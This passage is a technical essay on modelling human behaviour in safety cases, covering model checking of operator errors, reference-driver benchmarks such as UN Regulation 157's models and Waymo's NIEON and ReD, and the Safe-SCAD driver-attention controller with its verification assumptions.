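A proof by model checking covers every behaviour in the model, including combinations no tester would have tried, but no behaviour outside it. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, therefore describe the proof as applying to an "appropriately scaled model" of the system. The human part of the model is usually the hardest to get right. Wang and Pinto observe that engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, but rarely have a model of the operator.

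Small modelling decisions can determine the result. The search found the radiation hazard because Bolton and colleagues had included the delay in changing the beam power. If they had assumed that the power changed instantly, this sequence would have looked safe. They also showed that analysts can exclude a particular mistake from the search, and when they excluded pressing X instead of E, the original, dangerous design passed with one mistake allowed. Analysts need this option to find other problems besides the errors they can't prevent. But in a safety case, excluding this mistake amounts to claiming that operators never press the wrong key, and the Therac-25 operators often did.

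Another gap is how operators react to situations that the task model doesn't cover. If the simulated operator reaches a point where the tree offers no next step, the model checker abandons that path. A real operator would try something else, start again or give up, and Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis should include these reactions. The 2012 method also leaves out actions that come too early or too late.

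Probabilistic model checking can also account for how often each slip happens. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes its use on a pharmacy's procedures and on behaviour patterns learned from insulin pump patients, and the Safe-SCAD project has applied it to drivers' attention. However, the pharmacy analysis derived its error rates from expert estimates, which makes them hard to validate, as human error probabilities are in nuclear safety analysis.

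Bolton and colleagues concede that the results could be "meaningless" if the model is inaccurate, but reply that engineers can test a counterexample on the real system. With the radiation machine, an engineer could press the same keys with a radiation detector in place of the patient. If the detector records an overdose, the hazard is real, even if the model leaves out a great deal. If it doesn't, the engineer has found an error in the model with little effort. This convincingly defends model checking as a way to find hazards, provided that engineers have access to the machine. In a study of Apache helicopter procedures, Bolton and colleagues found 39 single errors that could lead to friendly fire. Some matched the profile of real incidents, but the researchers had no helicopter to test the rest on.

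If the search finds no harmful mistakes, engineers have no sequence to try, so a safety case that relies on that result needs separate evidence that the model is accurate. Engineers can measure the machine's delays and watch operators at work to see whether they follow the task tree. They can also generate tests from the model automatically and check whether the device and its users behave as the model predicts.

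## Reference drivers: a model of a competent human as the standard for automated cars

The safety case for a driverless car can depend on a model of a human driver, even though the car has no operator. This model, called a reference driver, represents the person whom the system replaces. It sets a minimum standard for the car, which must avoid any crash that a competent human would have avoided.

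Assuming that people react slowly is cautious in a model of an operator, but not in a reference driver model. If Boeing had assumed slower pilots, it would have had to make the 737 MAX safer. A regulator that assumes slower drivers allows automated cars to pass with worse performance, because more crashes count as unavoidable. Assuming very fast drivers may also reduce safety, by keeping a car off the road that would have been safer than the drivers it replaces.

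Reference drivers are also among the few human models that researchers have publicly tested against real emergencies, using recordings from instrumented cars.

### Two drivers in one regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways until they hand control back to the driver. An annex describes three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car in front changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car in front brakes hard. Engineers simulate each one with a model of a "competent and careful human driver". If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it too. UNECE offers two models as guidance, and both can brake but not steer.

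| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response to a cut-in | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The cars are on converging paths and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to assess the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Further condition | Less than 2 s to a collision at current speeds | None |
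| Strongest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² for a moderate risk, 6 m/s² for an imminent collision |

In performance model 1, the driver does not react until the other car leaves a zone of normal wandering, and then takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, however fast that car is moving sideways. If a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide and moves across at 0.5 metres per second, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the model driver can first brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over, so the model performs worst in the most urgent cut-ins.

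Performance model 2 uses fuzzy logic, which rates danger on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of calling a situation safe or unsafe. It compares the gap with two distances. If the other car braked as hard as it could, the driver could stop comfortably from the "safe" distance but would have to brake hard from the "unsafe" one. With *u* as the driver's speed and *v* as the other car's, in metres per second,

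*d*(safe) = 0.75*u* + *u*²/8 − *v*²/14 + 2

*d*(unsafe) = 0.75*u* + *u*²/12 − *v*²/14

At speeds of 20 and 15 metres per second, the safe and unsafe distances are 50.9 and 32.3 metres. The model subtracts a margin of 2 metres from the real gap, so a gap of 42 metres counts as 40. That is 59% of the way from safe to unsafe, so the driver applies 59% of comfortable braking, about 2.3 m/s². The driver can brake harder when a separate measure indicates imminent danger.

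The check for converging paths extends far ahead in time. In the same example, the driver would need about ten seconds to catch up with and pass the other car. If that car is 1.7 metres to the side and drifting closer at 0.2 metres per second, it would close the gap in 8.5 seconds. The model driver therefore brakes, even though the other car may only be wandering within its lane.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

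*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models in emergencies that real drivers had faced. The recordings came from SHRP2, a study that put cameras, radar and other sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 American volunteers. In each event, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver had to brake suddenly. The researchers excluded drivers who were distracted or steered away instead of braking, leaving 38 near-crashes.

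They used counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one thing changed. They reconstructed the paths of both cars from the video, then replaced the real driver's braking with each model's. The driver's car kept a constant speed until the model triggered the brakes, while the other car followed its recorded path. When the driver's car never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

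| | Real drivers | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median timing compared with the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Performance model 1 braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 events. In all three of its crashes, the other car was moving sideways fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. Performance model 2 braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them, and once braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

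The real drivers' clean record is partly due to how the sample was selected, because a near-crash by definition involves no crash. But only three of the 685 cut-ins that the sample came from were crashes, so the selection explains little of it. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was more like average or below-average drivers than competent and careful ones. A model of a competent and careful driver should therefore have braked earlier than these people did, but performance model 1 braked later.

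A regulator that uses performance model 1 as the standard may excuse an automated car for crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. One that uses performance model 2 may demand that the car prevent crashes that no careful human could, because the model driver has already slowed down for a harmless wobble before the real swerve begins. Earlier tests of the two models used everyday motorway traffic, which has too few emergencies to show how late performance model 1 reacts. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, describes a definition of a lane change that includes sideways speed as well as position, which would let a model respond sooner to a fast swerve.

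### Starting the clock at surprise

The US robotaxi company Waymo has its own reference driver, NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never drunk or sleepy and never looks away from the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that NIEON's reaction time varies. It starts when something violates the driver's expectations and is shorter if the danger becomes obvious quickly.

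Suppose a driver with right of way sees a car approaching on a side road. The car may be in view for many seconds, but the driver expects it to stop and has nothing to react to. The driver is first surprised when the car is too close to stop without braking unusually hard. Similarly, a brake light ahead is surprising on an empty motorway but not at a red traffic light.

To turn this into numbers, Waymo's researchers marked two moments in each recorded conflict: the first surprising evidence, and the point at which the danger should have been clear. For a car braking ahead, they put the second moment where the angle that the car fills in the driver's view is growing by 0.05 radians per second. They called the time between the two moments the ramp-up time, and fitted a straight line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, all with attentive drivers:

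response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

NIEON responds after 0.63 seconds if the danger is clear at once, and after 1.57 seconds if the danger takes two seconds to become clear.

The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounted for only about 30% of the variation between events. The line fitted averages better. In four driving simulator experiments, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and the line explained 62% of the variation between them, while a fixed reaction time would have explained none. However, the line predicted 2.36 seconds for the slowest group, which averaged 3.16 seconds.

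Marking the two moments takes human judgement, which makes the method slow. Waymo's annotators worked in pairs and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes how a computer could measure surprise instead, by comparing what road users do with the predictions of a model trained on traffic data.

### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's automated driving system in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Waymo first released the study in 2022, so the results describe its software at that time. The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its robotaxi service, and reconstructed those with good enough records. They then replayed 72 of the crashes with Waymo's system in place of one of the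 people involved.

In 39 simulations, the system had to respond to somebody else's mistake. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind, and no response would have helped. In 20, it avoided a crash without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. In the other 16, it had to brake or swerve hard, and NIEON was then tested in the same conflicts. NIEON can swerve as well as brake, and it reaches its full braking of 8.3 m/s² in under 0.3 seconds, so its manoeuvres are more forceful than those of either UN model.

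Waymo's system prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. All six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to respond before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the system's advantage mainly to earlier responses.

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence. There were only two conflicts in which one driver crashed and the other did not, and if the drivers were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of Waymo's system doing better in both. The injury results are stronger evidence, because the system had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts where NIEON crashed, which would happen by chance one time in 64. But all six were left turns, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of conflict.

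NIEON also models only the last-second response to a conflict. Until the conflict begins, it copies the speed and position of Waymo's system. In one crash, the real driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, but NIEON took over at exactly the limit. It could not slow down enough, and its risk of serious injury was slightly higher than the real driver's. NIEON also uses a single response time for each conflict, so it leaves out the differences between attentive drivers.

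### How ReD chooses between braking and steering

Waymo's newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), simulates how a driver arrives at a decision. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, describe it in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (*Nature Communications*, 2026).

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, living things act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. They do this by choosing the plan with the lowest expected free energy, a quantity that falls when a plan is likely to lead to preferred outcomes or to reduce uncertainty. ReD's simulated driver prefers to keep up speed, stay in lane, brake and steer gently, leave a safety margin and, above all, avoid a collision. It works in a repeating cycle:

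1. It estimates the other car's distance and speed from the size of the car's image and the rate at which the image grows. It cannot detect growth below a certain threshold.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other car, at first favouring those that obey traffic rules. Once the other car breaks a rule, it takes further violations more seriously.
3. It checks its current plan against these paths. The worse the plan looks, the faster surprise accumulates.
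4. When the accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, it tries out a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Otherwise it extends the current plan.
5. It carries out the first step of the plan. Moving the foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, two cars were travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, when the one in front braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to switch pedals, so it began to slow after 1.4 seconds. In another run, at 25 metres per second and a gap of one second, braking alone might not have prevented a collision, and the driver both braked and swerved. This choice came from weighing the preferences against each other, not from a rule for when to swerve.

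### Tests in three emergencies

| Emergency | Human data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front brakes | Published response times, and braking strength from real driving in the US and Africa | Tuning |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three versions, in a simulator in Leeds | Tuning |
| A car turns right into the driver's path at an intersection | 26 people for each of two versions, in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | Test |

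Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand until it fitted the data on braking and oncoming cars, and then ran it unchanged at the intersection.

The oncoming-car data come from *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, a car crossed into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. Most participants escaped a steep incursion by steering towards the opposite lane and a shallow one by steering towards the shoulder. At the medium angle, the car came straight at them, they could not tell which way it would go, and most crashed. Participants typically took 3.5 to 4.5 seconds to respond, far longer than any of the fixed delays in Regulation 157. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which drivers notice the danger, wait to see how it develops, and then act.

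ReD reproduced these results, including the crashes, colliding in 82% of runs at the medium angle. Its timing was less accurate when the angle was shallow, where it typically steered at least half a second later than people.

At the intersection, both ReD and the participants usually avoided a car that had stopped before pulling out, but often hit one that never stopped. ReD's median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This is good evidence for the model, because nobody had tuned it to these data. The researchers also used only each participant's first encounter, because people started to anticipate the conflict after that. The pilots in the detect-and-avoid experiments probably did the same.

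The evidence has gaps. About one participant in ten showed no visible reaction before hitting the car that never stopped, possibly because of distraction, which ReD doesn't model. ReD's response times also varied less than people's. Every test involved only one other vehicle, which didn't respond to the driver. The two detailed experiments took place in Britain and Canada, so the model may not fit drivers in countries with different habits and rules.

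### Should a reference driver crash as often as people do?

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time to see which mattered. Removing either the gradual build-up of surprise or the uncertainty about the other car's path let the simulated driver avoid every car that failed to stop at the intersection. Letting the simulated driver consider ten times as many plans reduced collisions at the medium angle from 82% to 52%. But these versions behaved less like people, so they were worse models of human driving.

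A scientific model should be realistic, but it is less obvious that a pass mark should be. Waymo presents ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but the data behind the model come from ordinary volunteers, most of whom crashed in the medium incursion. If a regulator used ReD as Regulation 157 uses its models, most of those crashes would count as unpreventable. If ReD considered the larger number of plans, over a third of them would count as preventable. This setting greatly affects how strict the standard is, yet there is no known value for how many plans a competent driver considers in half a second.

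Olleja concludes that observed behaviour alone is a problematic basis for safety targets. For example, the thesis finds that drivers who follow another car closely do little to compensate for the extra risk. A perfectly realistic reference driver would do the same. Regulators could instead start from a realistic model and make it more careful, as long as they state how much they changed it and why.

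### Who sets the pass mark

Waymo's researchers built NIEON, helped to build ReD, and use both to judge Waymo's own system. Four Waymo employees wrote the Chandler study and ran it on the company's simulator. Giving the reference driver a slightly longer response time would make Waymo's system look better, and an outsider might have trouble noticing this.

The Chandler study has some protection against this. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use them, and Scanlon and colleagues gave the system unusually long processing delays, which put it at a disadvantage. They also say they were demonstrating a method, not setting a target for automated cars. For ReD, Waymo points to the published research and to its work with regulators and the standards body SAE. It has released the model's code under a non-commercial licence, so researchers can test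 the reference driver, but not the system Waymo compares with it.

A regulator would not necessarily produce a better model. UNECE adopted performance model 1 without giving sources for its parameter values, and the model was slower than ordinary drivers in near-crashes. A university team was able to discover this by running the model on recorded near-crashes because the regulation lists every parameter. ReD needs the same independent testing, and researchers outside Waymo could start with the 38 near-crashes that revealed the flaw in performance model 1.

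Regulators may soon give manufacturers more choice over the reference driver. Under a proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no single approach would be presumed better. This would allow more accurate models than those in Regulation 157, but approval authorities will need the expertise to recognise a model that sets too low a standard.

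### Mistakes that people would not make

An automated car can outperform people in the situations where people crash and still fail in situations that people handle easily. It might stop in a fast lane because its software has mistaken a shadow for a wall. Records of human crashes are unlikely to contain such an event, so a test built from them would miss it. The 16 Chandler conflicts all began with another road user's action. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a wider Waymo test programme that is also limited to conflicts started by others.

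In the Chandler study, Scanlon and colleagues also put Waymo's system in the place of 52 road users who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash without an urgent manoeuvre. This is evidence that the system doesn't repeat common human mistakes, such as failing to give way, but not that it makes no mistakes of its own.

A reference driver should support only one part of the safety case. Olleja treats the comparison with humans as one component of the assessment, alongside compliance with functional safety standards and acceptance by other road users. Engineers can look for machine-specific failures by analysing how the sensors and software could fail, and by monitoring the cars in ordinary traffic, where an unnecessary emergency stop counts as a failure even if it causes no collision.

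## Safe-SCAD: predicting driver attention inside a verified controller

At automation level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car prompts them to. Safe-SCAD, a research project at the universities of York and Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype that estimates how well the driver would respond and issues alerts when attention is too low. According to the University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, a neural network makes the estimate, and conventional software with formal guarantees selects the alerts. Unlike a reference driver, which stands in for someone no longer in the car, Safe-SCAD's driver model runs inside the car and describes the person in the driving seat.

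### How long people take to take over

A safety case for such a car needs a takeover time, but published figures vary widely. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) lists averages from 0.87 seconds for braking to 19.8 seconds for responding to a countdown, and 40 seconds for stabilising the car. Some of this spread arises because researchers use different endpoints, and a driver may have a hand on the wheel long before the car is steady.

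A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, which Pakdamanian and colleagues summarise, accounts for some of the rest. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't busy with something like a handheld phone, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. The effect of urgency makes laboratory results hard to use. Drivers who get very little time will take over quickly, but they may have hurried, and another study found that the speed and quality of a takeover appeared to be independent. A safety case that relies on a short average takeover time would also need evidence that people drove well afterwards.

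Safe-D (2021), a US transport research programme, found that models based on looming (the growth of an object's image as it gets closer) fitted drivers' responses better than baseline reaction-time models. More recently, researchers have tried to adapt the takeover request to the driver. *Your Interface, Your Control* varied the timing of the request in a study with 37 people and the position of the visual warning in another with 29, while also varying the surroundings and the driver's other task. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, predicts takeover time to give different drivers enough time in different situations.

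### What Regulation 157 asks of the driver

UN Regulation No. 157, which contains the two reference drivers that can only brake, also has rules for handing control back to the real driver. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) summarises the original June 2020 text, which covered speeds of up to 60 km/h. The driver must be seated and belted. The car must recognise every situation that calls for a takeover request, such as approaching a road outside its design limits, and issue the request early enough for an attentive driver to resume driving safely. If the driver is inattentive, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill.

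The car must also judge whether the driver is available. The regulation suggests blinking, eye closure and deliberate head or body movements as signs, but manufacturers may choose their own method. If alerts fail to restore the driver's attention, the car must issue a takeover request. A UK consultation proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to recover before the car stops.

Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous, so Calinescu and colleagues treat it as a last resort. They designed Safe-SCAD to detect fading attention while an alert can still restore it.

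### What DeepTake predicts

DeepTake, the project's neural network, predicts whether the driver will respond to a takeover request, how long the response will take and how well the driver will handle the car afterwards. It uses data from the ten seconds before the request. Eye-tracking glasses record where the driver looks, how long the gaze rests on each object and the size of the pupils. A wearable sensor measures the heartbeat and the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises when people sweat under stress. The network also receives the car's speed, lane position and pedal angles, the driver's current activity, and the driver's answers to a questionnaire about stress and workload. The inputs total 21 features, which pass through three layers of 23, 14 and 8 neurons.

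Pakdamanian and colleagues collected the data in a simple driving simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a 30-inch monitor. While the car drove itself, participants talked to the experimenter, used their phones, read articles on a tablet or solved arithmetic problems. A short tone sounded roughly 13 seconds before a hazard. Each participant went through 45 events: 18 genuine alarms, 18 false alarms and 9 silent failures, in which a hazard appeared with no alarm. The false alarms and silent failures were meant to keep participants from trusting the system too much.

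| Prediction | Possible answers | DeepTake's accuracy | Next best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The driver takes over before the hazard, or does not | 96% | 92% |
| Time | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, or over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| Quality | The car moves one lane over, moves too far, or stays in the blocked lane | 83% | 82% |

Participants took over by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel at once, which ended the timing. People can press buttons before they understand why the car has asked them to. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) addresses the harder part of the task, which is gaining that understanding.

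DeepTake's clearest advantage over other methods is in predicting takeover time, but its three time classes are broad. When Pakdamanian and colleagues divided time into five classes, accuracy fell to 77%. Earlier systems reached 61% to 79% on various takeover predictions, but those figures are only a rough comparison because the systems differed in what they predicted and in the number of classes.

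### Seventeen people in a simulator

The data set's roughly two million observations are mostly repeated sensor readings, 2,560 for each of 765 events. The events involved only 17 people, because Pakdamanian and colleagues excluded three of the 20 participants for missing data. All 20 were aged 18 to 30 and were recruited through a university. Even if DeepTake had worked perfectly for all 17, by the arithmetic used in car makers' driver trials we could claim only that it works for at least 84% of similar people.

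Pakdamanian and colleagues sensibly kept each participant's data together, so that the network couldn't do well by recognising someone whose heart rate and pupils it had already learned from. They also added synthetic cases to the rarer classes by interpolating between real ones. This is a normal way to train a network on unbalanced data, but any synthetic cases in the test set would make the accuracy look too high.

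The participants may also have behaved unusually in the experiment. They faced 45 events in about an hour, or one every 80 seconds, and knew they were responsible for the car's safety even when it was driving itself. They had as much reason to expect trouble as the pilots in the detect-and-avoid experiments. A driver who hasn't heard an alarm for three months may react differently to the same tone, even with the same heart rate and direction of gaze.

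Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that the simple simulator may have influenced people's behaviour and that the network needs testing with real-world data. They would also drop the questionnaire for use on the road. The distance to the hazard, another input, may also be a problem there, because a car cannot supply it if it has failed to detect the hazard.

### Checking one prediction at a time

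The alert software can't determine from an average accuracy whether the latest prediction is reliable. The Safe-SCAD team therefore used a verification program called Marabou to look for regions around particular inputs where the network's prediction stays the same for every possible combination of readings. Within such a region, a small error in the heart-rate reading cannot change the prediction.

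That property is called robustness, and it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A network that classified every driver as attentive would be perfectly robust, even though it would be wrong about every inattentive driver. As a precaution, Calinescu and colleagues' 2021 design lowered the estimated level of attention whenever the readings fell outside the regions that had passed the robustness check.

The later version is part of DeepDECS, the method Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) use to build the alert controller in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. They retrained a network of DeepTake's design to classify drivers as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Two checks run on each new prediction.

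- The confidence check passes if the network gives its answer a probability of at least 0.8. Networks are often poor judges of their own accuracy, so the researchers first calibrate these probabilities. With good calibration, about 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are correct.
- The robustness check passes if no change to the input within a fixed small distance could alter the answer.

The checks separate better predictions from worse ones. In the test data, the network recognised a semi-attentive driver 72% of the time when both checks passed, 46% when only the confidence check passed, and 37% when both failed, which is little better than guessing among the three levels.

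### Turning test errors into probabilities

The researchers then need to tell the controller how wrong the network is likely to be. They run it on test data for which they know the true level of attention and count the results in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true level and a column for each answer. DeepDECS makes a separate matrix for each combination of check results. The probability it takes from them is

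*p*(*k*, *k*′, *v*) = *C*ᵥ[*k*, *k*′] / *N*ₖ

Here *k* is the true level, *k*′ is the level the network predicts and *v* is the result of the checks. *C*ᵥ[*k*, *k*′] is the number of test cases with those three values, and *N*ₖ is the number of test cases whose true level is *k*.

As an illustration with one check and two levels, imagine 100 test cases with an inattentive driver:

| | Network answers "inattentive" | Network answers "attentive" |
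|---|---|---|
| Check passed | 54 | 6 |
| Check failed | 20 | 20 |

The four probabilities are 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. Without the check, the controller's only information would be that the network misses 26% of inattentive drivers. The check lets the controller leave the driver alone after an "attentive" prediction that passes and use a gentle alert after one that fails. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes this as reacting confidently to trustworthy predictions and conservatively to the others.

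Calinescu and colleagues state that the formula is exact only if the test data are unlimited and represent real use. They tested on a quarter of the DeepTake data set, which would be about 190 cases if each takeover event counts once. Three levels, three answers and several check results divide those cases into many small groups, so some of the probabilities that DeepDECS treats as known must be quite uncertain.

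### A Markov chain of driver attention

A Markov chain describes a system that moves between states at random, where the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Each state in Safe-SCAD's chain includes the driver's true level of attention, the network's latest prediction, the check results and the alerts in use. The car has three kinds of alert (visual, acoustic and haptic, such as a vibration), so it can use eight combinations, including no alert.

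The chain repeats this cycle every four seconds. The car applies the chosen alerts, the driver's attention changes or stays the same, the network classifies it, and the controller picks the next alerts. The controller has no access to the driver's true attention level, but the model tracks it because the risk depends on it.

A driver's chance of moving between the three levels of attention depends on which alerts are on, so the model needs 72 probabilities. For example, an attentive driver with no alerts on has a 0.99775 chance of still being attentive at the next check. An inattentive driver with all three alerts on has a 0.809 chance of still being inattentive. Calinescu and colleagues calculated these probabilities from historical data. In the 2021 design paper, they had said that the rates at which attention changes were much harder to determine than the controller's timing, and had suggested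 taking those rates from published studies, manufacturers' experiments or observations of cars in use.

The researchers give each check a risk score of 0 if the driver is attentive, 1 if semi-attentive and 4 if inattentive. Alerts get nuisance scores, which are higher when the driver was already paying attention. Using all three alerts at once scores 20 points with an attentive driver and 6 otherwise. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected totals must not exceed 100 for risk and 6,000 for nuisance.

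PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates these totals. An ordinary model checker, such as the one that found the radiation overdose, determines whether a bad state is reachable. PRISM can also calculate how likely each state is after each step, and from that the average score accumulated over a trip. It does this without simulation, so rare sequences of events are weighted correctly.

### Choosing the alerts

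A controller is a list that assigns a combination of alerts to each possible network output. Without the checks, there are three outputs and 8³ = 512 possible lists. With both checks, there are twelve cases and about 69 billion possible lists. The researchers searched this space with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates, combines them and alters them. PRISM calculated each candidate's risk and nuisance.

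More alerts usually mean less risk but more nuisance, so no single list is best. The algorithm looks for Pareto-optimal controllers, for which no alternative reduces one score without raising the other. A manufacturer can choose among them. The search only approximates the optimal set, so it may miss slightly better controllers, but PRISM has checked the limits for every controller the search returns.

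Calinescu and colleagues measured how far these controllers were from those possible with an error-free network. The average distance was 300 without any checks, 48 with the confidence check, 78 with the robustness check and 41 with both. Most of the benefit came from the confidence check, which is the simpler one. They also proved that, if the measured probabilities are correct, adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller need not use the check's result.

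They calculated the driver results from the Markov chain. For a second application, a robot avoiding collisions, they also ran the finished controllers in a simulator, and the results came closer to the model's predictions on longer journeys. The journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024), again evaluates the method in simulation.

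### What happens if drivers lapse more often

A simplified model shows how much the guarantee depends on the driver's probabilities of lapsing and recovering. In it, the driver is either attentive or inattentive, the network is always right, and all three alerts come on as soon as the driver lapses. At each check, an attentive driver lapses with probability 0.00225 and an inattentive one recovers with probability 0.191. Both figures come from the DeepDECS model, although in that model a driver who leaves the attentive state may become only semi-attentive.

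If *q* is the chance that the driver is inattentive at one check, the chance at the next is

*q*(next) = 0.00225 × (1 − *q*) + 0.809 × *q*

If the driver starts out attentive, *q* soon settles at 0.00225 / (0.00225 + 0.191) = 0.0116. A 45-minute trip has 675 checks, and each one made while the driver is inattentive adds 4 to the risk, so the expected total is about 31, below the limit of 100. This driver lapses about once every half hour and recovers after about 21 seconds.

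If real drivers lapse with a chance of 0.01 at each check, or about once every seven minutes, the expected risk is about 134, which exceeds the limit. The controller hasn't changed, and the proof is still valid for the original chain. The expected risk exceeds the limit once the chance of a lapse passes about 0.007, a little over three times the assumed value. That isn't a large margin for a figure that has to cover drivers as different as bored commuters, night-shift workers going home and teenagers with phones.

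Even if the expected value is correct, individual trips can differ widely from it. The limit of 100 corresponds to 100 seconds of inattention on an average trip, but it would also permit 1,000 seconds on one trip in ten and none on the others. In the simplified model with the original figures, about 22% of trips have no lapse at all. The risk scores also aren't tied to crashes, so an engineer using the limit in a safety case would still have to show how a score of 100 relates to the chance of someone being hurt.

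### Errors that repeat for the same driver

DeepDECS assumes that the network's error at each check depends only on the driver's true level of attention, not on earlier errors. If the network misses an inattentive driver one time in three, the chance of missing the same driver five times in a row is then 1 in 243. This assumption is convenient but hard to believe, because if the network misreads a driver whose glasses interfere with the eye tracker, or whose resting heart rate is unusual, it will misread that driver again four seconds later.

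In the two-level model, the risk depends heavily on whether the network's misses are independent or concentrated in particular drivers. Suppose the network misses one in three checks on inattentive drivers and, as an extreme case, drivers recover only when an alert is on. If the misses are independent, drivers recover more slowly and the expected risk rises from 31 to about 46. If the network instead always recognises inattention in two-thirds of drivers and never in the rest, the average risk is about 460, because the drivers it never recognises stay inattentive for the rest of the trip after their first lapse.

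Both versions of the network would have the same confusion matrix. Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with crews that misunderstand one step and then fail the next. Fixing this in Safe-SCAD would mean measuring how often errors repeat within one person's data, which requires long recordings of many people, and adding that persistence to the chain.

### What was proved, measured and assumed

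The word "verified" in this project refers to several different things:

| Statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The controller keeps expected risk and nuisance within the limits in the Markov chain | Proof, by probabilistic model checking |
| Small changes to an input that passes the robustness check cannot alter the answer | Proof |
| The network misreads each level of attention at certain rates | Measurement, on data from a driving simulator |
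| The test data represent the drivers and conditions the car will meet | Assumption |
| Attention lapses and recovers at certain rates under each combination of alerts | Estimates from historical data |
| The network's errors at successive checks are independent | Assumption built into the chain |
| An inattentive driver is four times as risky as a semi-attentive one | The researchers' choice |

The proofs are useful because they rule out mistakes in the controller's logic and let a manufacturer recalculate the risk within hours if better data arrive. But the drivers were always a more doubtful part of the system than the controller. In the simplified example, a plausible change in the drivers raised the risk more than fourfold, and further verification of the software would not have revealed it.

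### Do the alerts help?

The chain assumes that alerts restore drivers' attention. Calinescu and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from historical data and evaluated the controller in simulation, so their results don't show whether its alerts help real drivers. Even in the model, an inattentive driver with all three alerts on has only a 19% chance of becoming more attentive by the next check, four seconds later. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 67 metres in that time.

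Alerts can also do harm, because people may switch off or ignore a system that annoys them. The nuisance score is supposed to prevent this, but the researchers chose its values themselves, and the chain has no state for a driver who has begun to ignore alerts.

Some direct evidence supports adapting alerts to the driver. In a 2024 thesis, Umpaipant used a large, immersive driving simulator and gave some drivers a typing task. Drivers responded faster when the strength of the alert matched their mental load, and strong alerts produced the fastest reactions in distracted drivers. These results support the general idea behind Safe-SCAD, but not the probabilities in its model.

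### How much depends on the prediction

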